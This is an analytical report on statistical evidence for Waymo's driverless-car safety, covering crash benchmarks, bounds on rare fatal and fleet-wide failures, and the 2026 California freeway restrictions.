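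Newer cars have better safety equipment, and insurance data give a rough measure of how much it matters. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which other people make against the driver or company they hold responsible for a crash. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and added a comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

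| Claims over 25 million miles | Reduction against all human-driven cars | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average car and 90 percent fewer than newer cars, so its claims were 8 percent of the first benchmark and 10 percent of the second. The newer cars must therefore have had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car. Applying the same reduction to serious crashes would lower the expected number from 58 to about 46.

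Liability claims also reflect who was responsible, which Waymo's crash counts don't. Its cars do well on both measures, so the low crash count doesn't include a large number of crashes that Waymo caused. However, Waymo collaborated on both studies, so they are only partly independent.

#### Time of day and speed

Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match its benchmark to the hours its cars drive. This may make Waymo look worse than it is. In one independent sample, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the expected number of crashes should be higher.

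Speed is a bigger concern. In the same sample, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was missing from about a quarter of the human records. A half-mile square can contain both a quiet street and a fast main road. If Waymo's cars use the quiet street more than human drivers do, their crashes will be less severe even if they drive no better. Crash shares can't show how large this effect is without mileage by speed limit, which nobody has.

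Several errors could also act together. If we apply the discount for newer cars, remove the 29 percent location adjustment, and assume that half of serious human crashes involve people too impaired or distracted to be a fair comparison, the expected count falls to about 18. Three crashes would still be 83 percent below that, and E would be about 1,000. Adding a large effect of speed could bring the record close to the threshold, but every error would have to favour Waymo.

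### What independent researchers found

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers.

Waymo accounts for crashes that people didn't report by adding them to the human count. Teoh and colleagues left the human count alone and removed from the driverless count the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Three researchers judged 736 crashes from several operators, using the companies' descriptions. For each crash, at least two of them agreed or all three settled the judgment in discussion. They found that 22 percent were, or might have been, worth reporting. The federal data, which provide a check on these judgments,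 mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes judged reportable and 16 percent of those judged too minor.

Waymo had 64 reportable crashes without a human driver in the car, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction that Waymo itself reported, though the researchers used a different method. Another seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no injuries that the researchers could confirm. Counting all seven as injury crashes for Waymo, and no unknown cases for human drivers, would still leave a reduction of about 72 percent.

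Some results were less favourable. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was only 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where it had just two such crashes. It had three reportable crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had. Waymo's later and much larger dataset shows 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes, so the earlier figure may have been bad luck, but the IIHS data don't show a benefit for cyclists.

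#### The San Francisco benchmark

The two sets of human injury rates also differ in a way that neither source discusses much. Removing the 32 percent correction makes them easier to compare.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected (injury crashes per million miles) | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

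The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks match almost perfectly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense neighbourhoods where its cars spend most of their time. The benchmarks also cover different years, and many California crash records lack coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match places by name. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes.

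The conclusion still holds if San Francisco's serious-crash benchmark was also 3.6 times too high. The expected total would then be about 34 crashes, and the reduction would be 91 percent. Without San Francisco, there was one crash against 25 expected, a 96 percent reduction, and E is above 100,000.

#### Evidence that needs no mileage

Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo's mileage. Jang avoided this by looking only at rear-end crashes that were serious enough to compare. On average, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95 percent interval 5 to 23). The number of miles driven and the choice of neighbourhoods have little effect on that ratio.

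Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40 percent less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. The estimate is imprecise, and its interval just reaches no difference, but it does not support the alternative explanation that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them. It also fits Waymo's own data, in which rear-end crashes show one of the smallest improvements. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, out of 183 injury crashes in total, where human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected.

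Journalists have also reviewed individual crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that it classed as serious under a much broader definition than Waymo's. It concluded that Waymo was unlikely to have been able to prevent most of them. But crash descriptions come largely from the company, and their wording can mislead. When Jang had a language model read them, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which contact data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The benchmark comparison avoids this problem because it counts every crash, whoever caused it.

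### Did the early estimates shrink?

Trials stopped early tend to exaggerate benefits, so Waymo's early figures might have overstated the benefit too. The table shows successive estimates for serious-injury-or-worse crashes. The counts are inferred from the published percentages, and the last column gives the lower end of the exact 95 percent interval.

| Data through | Miles (millions) | Actual / expected | Reduction | Could be as low as |
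|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.1 | Too few miles | Not reported | – |
| Early 2025 | 56.7 | 2 / 13 | 85% | 44% |
| June 2025 | About 96 | 2 / 22 | 91% | 67% |
| September 2025 | 127 | 3 / 30 | About 90% | 71% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 3 / 38 | 92% | 77% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 3 / 50 | 94% | 83% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 3 / 58 | 95% | 85% |

The September 2025 row is the least certain because its figure comes from The Daily Perspective's *Waymo's Safety Record Marks a Turning Point for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which attributed it to the following release, where it doesn't fit.

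These estimates grew over time. The last column matters more than the headline percentage because it shows how uncertain the early estimates were. In June 2025, the estimate was the 91 percent reduction that Slotkin cited, but the data were compatible with a true reduction as low as 67 percent. A year later, that lower limit was 85 percent.

The estimated reduction in injuries of any kind fell at first. It was 85 percent in the first version of the 7.1-million-mile study and 80 percent in the published version. With only 20 expected crashes, one extra crash would account for the difference between the two versions. The estimate was 73 percent when Waymo opened its data website in September 2024. It was back to 80 percent at 96 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), and has been about 82 percent in each release since December 2025.

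Much of that recovery came from a change in the benchmark. The 73 percent figure predates the location adjustment, which raised the injury benchmark by 29 percent. Against the higher benchmark, the same record would have shown a reduction of about 79 percent. The adjustment was sensible, but a regulator should recalculate every old estimate whenever the benchmark changes.

#### The new miles on their own

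Each release includes the miles and crashes from all earlier ones, so a lucky start would keep making later figures look better. Subtracting the previous release's totals from the current ones gives the new miles and Waymo's crashes over those miles. The expected crash counts can't be subtracted this way because Waymo revised its benchmark rates between releases.

| Miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag crashes (per million miles) | Injury crashes (per million miles) |
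|---|---|---|---|
| First 170.7 million | 3 | 48 (0.28) | 122 (0.71) |
| Next 49.9 million | 0 | 18 (0.36) | 34 (0.68) |
| Next 50.7 million | 0 | 14 (0.28) | 27 (0.53) |

The second row includes all of Atlanta's miles up to March 2026, because the previous release left the city out. The drop in injury crashes in the last row could be chance, and late reports might still add crashes to that row. The table does rule out a sharp deterioration as the fleet grew.

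The serious crashes are more informative. Applying the June 2026 benchmark rates to the miles added in each city gives about 22 expected crashes in the latest 100 million miles, and Waymo recorded none. By itself, that implies a reduction of at least 83 percent. Almost all of this driving took place after Slotkin had published his essay and named the outcome, so it is the closest thing in the record to a fresh trial of his claim. Some police reports may still be missing for the most recent months, but about a dozen serious crashes would have to be missing to bring this result below the threshold.

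### The claim that passes

Waymo's fleet has had far fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes per mile than the existing mix of human drivers, on surface streets in the areas where it has done most of its driving. This claim passes the stopping rule, but the size of the benefit is less certain than its existence because the confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the benchmark. An official who wants a cautious planning figure could use a 70 percent reduction, which is the lower end of the interval if the benchmark crash rate is twice the true rate.

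Several claims people often attach to this record haven't been through the same test. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show how many deaths it prevents. The comparison leaves out freeways and combines many versions of the software, so it can't establish how safe the newest version is on a new kind of road. No one has shown from crash rates that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

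The result doesn't extend to other companies either. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but they couldn't calculate a comparable crash rate because Cruise hadn't published the mileage they needed. A company asking for the same permission to expand should first have to supply that mileage.

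## Bounding rare catastrophic harm

Waymo's record provides strong evidence about serious injuries, much less about deaths, and almost none about disasters, such as a software fault that makes hundreds of cars crash on the same day. The observed rate of an event that rare will often be zero, even if the true rate isn't. A regulator therefore needs to know the highest rate that the record can't rule out.

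### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, and its true rate is λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of having none is exp(−λ*n*), which is about 5 percent when λ*n* is 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no deaths would be less than 5 percent likely. So 3/*n* is approximately the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

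After one death, the upper bound is the rate at which the fleet would have only a 5 percent chance of one death or none. If we write *m* for λ*n*, the Poisson distribution gives exp(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05, so *m* is 4.74. For two deaths, we add *m*²/2 inside the brackets and get 6.30. For three, we also add *m*³/6 and get 7.75.

The last column of the table uses the 2024 American death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, from *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano et al.).

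| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below the national average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 646 million |

### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of this method is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Schneier quoted its abstract alongside Slotkin's essay as a reason to look for measures other than side-by-side crash comparisons. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

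| Goal, with 95 percent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Measure a death rate similar to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that a fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths is safer | 11 billion | About 500 years |

For the last goal, a fleet that drove the often-quoted 5 billion miles would have only a 50 percent chance of showing the difference. Driving 11 billion miles raises the chance to 80 percent. For a fleet with 5 percent fewer deaths, the distance is 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting their cars on sale.

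Fleets are now much larger than RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than four times what those 100 cars would drive in a year.

The benefit may also be much larger than 20 percent, which makes it easier to detect. RAND's formula doesn't work well in that case, because it relies on a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using this approximation with low crash numbers. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths, the formula gives about 177 million miles. That can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. Exact Poisson probabilities, with the 2024 death rate, give more sensible answers:

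| True reduction in deaths | Miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that the fleet is safer |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 10 billion |
| 50% | 1.6 billion |
| 80% | 525 million |
| 90% | 395 million |

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, so it must have passed RAND's threshold of 275 million miles within days. But that distance would have been enough only if there had been no deaths.

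At least three people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

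The Dallas death falls outside Waymo's published data, which stop in June and don't cover that city. The other two match the two deaths in Slotkin's count, which also includes one serious injury, so they account for two of Waymo's three serious-injury-or-worse crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would have had 3.3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Two deaths over that distance give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national rate, and a lower bound of about a ninth of the national rate. In the always-valid test, with *r* at 0.5, E is only 1.3. The data on deaths therefore give almost no evidence that Waymo is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

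The national rate is also a rough benchmark. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's other benchmarks count crashed vehicles. If we left out the deaths that Waymo's cars didn't cause, a fair comparison would also leave out deaths in crashes that the human driver didn't cause. The first change would lower the upper bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles, but the second would lower the benchmark too.

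Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test for an effect on deaths. It has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes and says it will later report how its cars compare. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied driverless-car safety, told The New Republic that Waymo will have to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out". The magazine also reported that Waymo had walked back a claim to be reducing deaths already.

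Koopman's figure is about right for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 12 deaths over a billion miles. A fleet would pass the test if it had six or fewer. A fleet whose true death rate was 80 percent lower than that of human drivers would almost certainly pass, and one whose rate was half as high would have about a 60 percent chance. At its current pace, Waymo would reach a billion miles around the start of 2030.

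#### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Waymo replies that its cars already have far fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes, a category that includes deaths, and that they don't speed, drink or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. To test the second point, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

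This is good evidence that Waymo's cars would avoid many of the crashes that kill people now, though the simulations are Waymo's own. But a set of human crashes contains only human mistakes, so it can't reveal a new kind of crash that only software would cause.

The reply based on serious injuries is weaker than it looks. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or worse and about 3.3 deaths, or roughly one death for every 18 crashes. Two of Waymo's three such crashes were fatal. If each had only a one-in-18 chance of being fatal, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be about 1 percent. Three crashes are too few to establish a different ratio, and the national death rate may not apply to these cities. But a likely explanation is that Waymo's cars cause so few serious crashes that most of the remaining ones are violent crashes started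 by other people, which the software is less able to prevent. If so, deaths will fall by a smaller percentage than serious crashes, which are down 95 percent. The death count so far is about 40 percent below the national rate, with a very wide margin of error.

### When miles are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays constant and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make the same assumptions in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They accept that the assumptions may not hold but consider them a tolerable approximation in many practical cases. The approximation is probably tolerable for ordinary crashes. A driver running a red light in Phoenix, for example, has no effect on a crash in Atlanta.

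Driverless cars, however, share their software, so a fault that appears only in an unusual situation may make every car in that situation fail in the same way. The school-bus violations were a mild example, in which one fault led many cars to make the same mistake. Incidents continued after the December 2025 recall, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). A bad update, a cyberattack or the loss of a phone network could affect a whole city's cars within minutes.

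Such a failure could kill people without a crash, for example if hundreds of stalled cars blocked evacuation routes during a wildfire. The same article describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting, and notes that delays to emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data.

The amount of evidence about fleet-wide failures depends more on time than on miles. A thousand cars driving on the same day cover a thousand times the mileage of one car, but they are exposed to only one day's worth of network faults, attacks and updates. Waymo has run driverless taxis in Phoenix since 2020. Six years without a mass failure give an upper bound of 3/6 failures per year, or one every two years. Doubling the fleet would not lower this bound.

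#### A good average with a hidden disaster

Suppose a self-driving fleet travels 500 million miles a year. Crashes would kill six people a year if humans drove those miles. Ordinary crashes involving the fleet kill 90 percent fewer, or 0.6 a year. But each year there is also a 2 percent chance of a mass failure that kills 500 people.

| Source of harm | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Human drivers over the same distance | 6 |
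| Fleet: ordinary crashes | 0.6 |
| Fleet: mass failure (2% × 500) | 10 |
| Fleet: total | 10.6 |

On average, this fleet kills more people than the drivers it replaces, but it has a 90 percent chance of going five years without a mass failure. In that case, its record would show about three deaths, compared with 30 for human drivers. E would be about 400,000, and every test described so far would support expansion.

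If a mass failure would kill 500 people, the fleet would do more harm than good once the annual chance of one exceeded 1.08 percent. At that rate, mass failures would kill an average of 5.4 people a year, as many as the fleet otherwise saves. By the rule of three, ruling out a chance that high would take about 280 years without a mass failure. The result depends as much on the death toll as on the probability. If a mass failure would kill 50 people instead, the fleet would average 1.6 deaths a year and still be much safer than human drivers. The fleet's record so far cannot distinguish between a failure that would kill 50 people and one that would kill 500.

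Anyone who claims a catastrophic risk should have to describe a plausible mechanism, such as a single update server that can reach every car at once. Otherwise, people could block any technology by inventing a disaster and giving it a probability of 2 percent. Many human-driven cars also receive software updates over the internet, and few people propose banning them. But neither these objections nor an excellent crash record justifies assuming that the probability of catastrophe is zero.

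### How medicine finds rare harms

Drug regulators know that trials will miss rare side effects, and they rely partly on reports made after approval to find them. A classic case is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998.

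By July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine that month, after infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Investigators then compared 429 infants who had developed intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found that the risk was about 22 times higher than normal from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated that vaccinating every American infant would cause one extra case per 4,670 to 9,474 infants.

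The rule of three shows why the trials had little chance of finding this. If a vaccine harms one infant in 10,000, researchers need to vaccinate 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one extra case, and more to distinguish the extra cases from those that occur anyway. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in a trial. The first of these vaccines reached American infants in 2006, so the country went more than six years without a rotavirus vaccine.

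Similarly, early airbags sometimes killed the people they were meant to protect, and manufacturers redesigned them as evidence accumulated. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017.

The RotaShield vaccine harmed infants one at a time, usually soon after a dose, so doctors could notice a pattern and officials could stop the vaccinations in time to protect most of the infants who would otherwise have been harmed. An uncommon fault in how a driverless fleet handles cyclists would probably cause injuries in a similar pattern, so the first few could warn people in time to prevent most of the rest. A fault that affects every car at once might give no such warning, because all the harm could happen in the first event.

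### Adding evidence from outside the record

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. American and European rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

In the 1990s, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini called such requirements "ultra-high", because a system could fall well short of them and still pass any practical test. They also calculated that, if we start with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be confident that it will keep running without failure for a long time, we need evidence beyond its record, such as how engineers designed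 and checked it.

Regulators differ on whether to require statistical evidence of safety, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). For design faults, Western aviation regulators don't ask for a statistical demonstration and instead check that the developer followed good engineering practice. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence of good engineering and also independent checks, including statistical testing.

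#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods can combine a driving record with evidence about the design, but they normally need a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when there have been few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor gives a target rate ε and a probability θ that the system already meets it. The method then considers every prior consistent with those figures and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If nobody has died in *n* miles, the confidence that the death rate is below a limit *p* is at least:

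θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × exp(−(*p* − ε)*n*))

Under the least favourable prior, a system that misses its target has a death rate just above *p*. If its rate were much higher, somebody would probably have died already.

Suppose *p* is RAND's human death rate and the target ε is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the cars meet the target ε needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out 10 percent sure needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million miles falls between the two.

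The prior requires being 90 percent sure, before any road testing, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a strong assumption. The result is also fragile, because under the same formulas a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The prior allows a good system's fatality rate to be almost zero, so even one death is strong evidence that the system isn't a good one. It would be unreasonable to draw that conclusion if the car was hit while stopped at a red light, so the method needs a definition of failure that excludes crashes the car could not have prevented.

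#### Confidence for a limited time

A regulator can judge a fleet's safety a few months at a time instead of deciding today whether it will be safe for the next 30 years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that we can understand aircraft certification in this way. About a thousand test flights can't justify confidence in the tens of millions of flights that a successful aircraft type will make, but together with evidence about the design, they may justify confidence in the first six months of operation with a small number of aircraft. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

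Bishop and colleagues worked out how much future operation a system's safe record can justify. In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it does have one, they assume the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The table shows how confident the assessor must be at the start that the system has no dangerous faults to conclude that it will not fail over a given future period.

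| Future period, relative to the safe past | Initial confidence needed for a 5% risk | Initial confidence needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as long | 95% | 99% |

The method is useful when the future period is short, but when that period is a hundred times as long as the past one, the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's initial confidence.

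An assessor can apply the same approach to the fleet with the hidden disaster by counting years instead of miles. Five years without a mass failure can keep the risk for the sixth year to about 1 percent, roughly the break-even point, if the assessor was 86 percent sure from the start that no fleet-wide fault existed. That condition is demanding, but engineers could at least argue about whether they have met it, whereas nobody can wait 280 years. A growing fleet complicates the calculation for ordinary crashes, because more cars use up the supported mileage sooner.

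The weak point is the initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for ordinary public roads is free of dangerous faults, and for such cars they use a low failure rate instead of zero. They also cite expensive, carefully checked systems that had serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. If the initial confidence is misplaced, people on the road are exposed to the risk while the evidence is being collected.

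A regulator should therefore ask for the evidence behind that confidence separately from the crash record. This evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo already prepares one and later checks it against crash statistics. For fleet-wide failures, the safety case should identify everything the cars share, including software, maps, networks and update servers, and estimate how many cars could fail together. It should include tests of what the cars do when each shared part fails, and show that the company can't send an untested update to every car at once. Independent engineers should review it, because a company that wants to expand has a reason to overstate its initial confidence.

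## Judging whether the record covers new roads, cities and software

Crash counts and safety cases both describe a particular system in specific operating conditions (the roads, places, weather and speeds in which it may drive). A company that wants to expand usually asks to operate outside those conditions, so the regulator has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

Drug regulators face the same problem, because a trial gives evidence about the kind of patients who took part, at the dose they took. Flecainide was one of the drugs that increased deaths among heart attack survivors in CAST, but doctors still prescribe it for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy.

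A company that wants to sell an approved drug for a new disease, or at a much higher dose, normally has to supply new evidence, but it doesn't always have to start over. For example, when a company brings a drug to a new country, regulators sometimes ask only for a small bridging study, which checks whether local patients respond as the earlier ones did.

A driverless fleet can move beyond the conditions its evidence covers when it starts using new kinds of road, enters new cities or weather, or changes its software or vehicles. A different company can also cite the first company's record to ask for the same permission.

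### Why freeways need their own evidence

Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets only, so its 95 percent reduction in serious-injury-or-worse crashes is not evidence about freeways, and Waymo doesn't claim it is. It calls the crash record retrospective validation and relies on its safety case to judge whether the cars are ready for something new.

Freeways might seem easier to drive because they have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, and they are safer for human drivers. In the 50 most populous American urban areas, people are in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo research reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026).

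But safer roads make a benefit harder to prove. If serious crashes follow the same ratio as fatal ones, human drivers would have about 0.09 per million freeway miles, compared with 0.21 on Waymo's surface streets. With *r* at 0.5, a fleet with no serious crashes would need about 64 million freeway miles to reach an E of 20, rather than the 28 million it would need on surface streets.

Freeways also have different kinds of crashes. Waymo's largest safety gains on surface streets came at intersections, which freeways don't have, and its gains were much smaller for rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways. When the software can't work out what to do, the car can usually stop on a city street, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

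### The 2026 freeway restrictions

Waymo's trouble on freeways began in construction zones. Its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events, and in May it took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026).

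In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 driverless vehicles for a software update, which the company installs itself. According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described a gradual return at the end of July.

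The update did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo later counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

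California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, after finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering zones where construction workers and equipment were present. The DMV stressed that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

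Waymo replied that the incidents the DMV cited had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". It also paused freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the cars had been using freeways in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

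On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and came after a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer whose directions it had been following. Waymo had finished the intersection update on 6 November. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo still had no remedy for closed lanes except keeping its cars off freeways.

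KQED says the order also bars testing on California's freeways, but Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Both could be true if Waymo is testing in other states.

#### Was California right?

The lack of injuries is Waymo's best argument, but eleven incidents are too few to show that driving into closed lanes is safe. Even if each incident had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, all eleven would end without one about one time in 20. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation implies, because some of the cars entered the same closure together.

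Eleven incidents in six weeks, after a recall for much the same behaviour, also make "largely isolated" hard to accept. In Waymo's favour, nobody can show that its cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do, because there is no reliable figure for human drivers. But the DMV didn't need that comparison, because it had evidence of a specific fault that remained after the company thought it had fixed it, and the people most at risk were road workers who had not agreed to take part.

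The DMV's decision to leave surface streets alone also fits the evidence. Waymo's crash record is a good reason to let its cars keep driving on those streets, but it doesn't address the DMV's complaint about freeways. The incidents count against the part of the safety case that covers freeway construction, and Waymo has to support that part with new evidence.

### New cities and new weather

Moving to a new city is usually a smaller step than moving to a new kind of road, but human crash rates vary widely between cities. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so a fleet with a third of the national rate everywhere would be no safer than Boston's drivers but would have almost 90 percent fewer fatal crashes per mile than drivers in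 Memphis. The regulator therefore needs a local benchmark to interpret results from any city.

The fleet's own crash rate may also change, particularly with the weather. Of Waymo's 271 million miles, 159 million were in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where rain is rare. In spring 2026, flooding exposed a fault that no amount of driving in dry weather would have revealed. On higher-speed roads, a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as an interim measure. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and trouble with cars driving into flooded areas.

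### New software under an old record

Waymo's published figures combine all its software versions. Waymo argues that pooling gives more statistical power and that car-safety researchers have long done something similar. Both reasons have merit. Human drivers would have only three or four serious crashes over the roughly 17 million miles Waymo's fleet covers in a month, so a new version that had none in its first month would bring E to only about 6. Studies of airbags also combine many designs to estimate how well airbags work in general.

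However, pooling can hide a sudden deterioration. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. Over the next 50 million miles, about three months of driving, they would have about 11 serious crashes. The pooled record would then contain 14 crashes, against 69 expected for human drivers. That is still an 80 percent reduction, with an E of about 60 billion.

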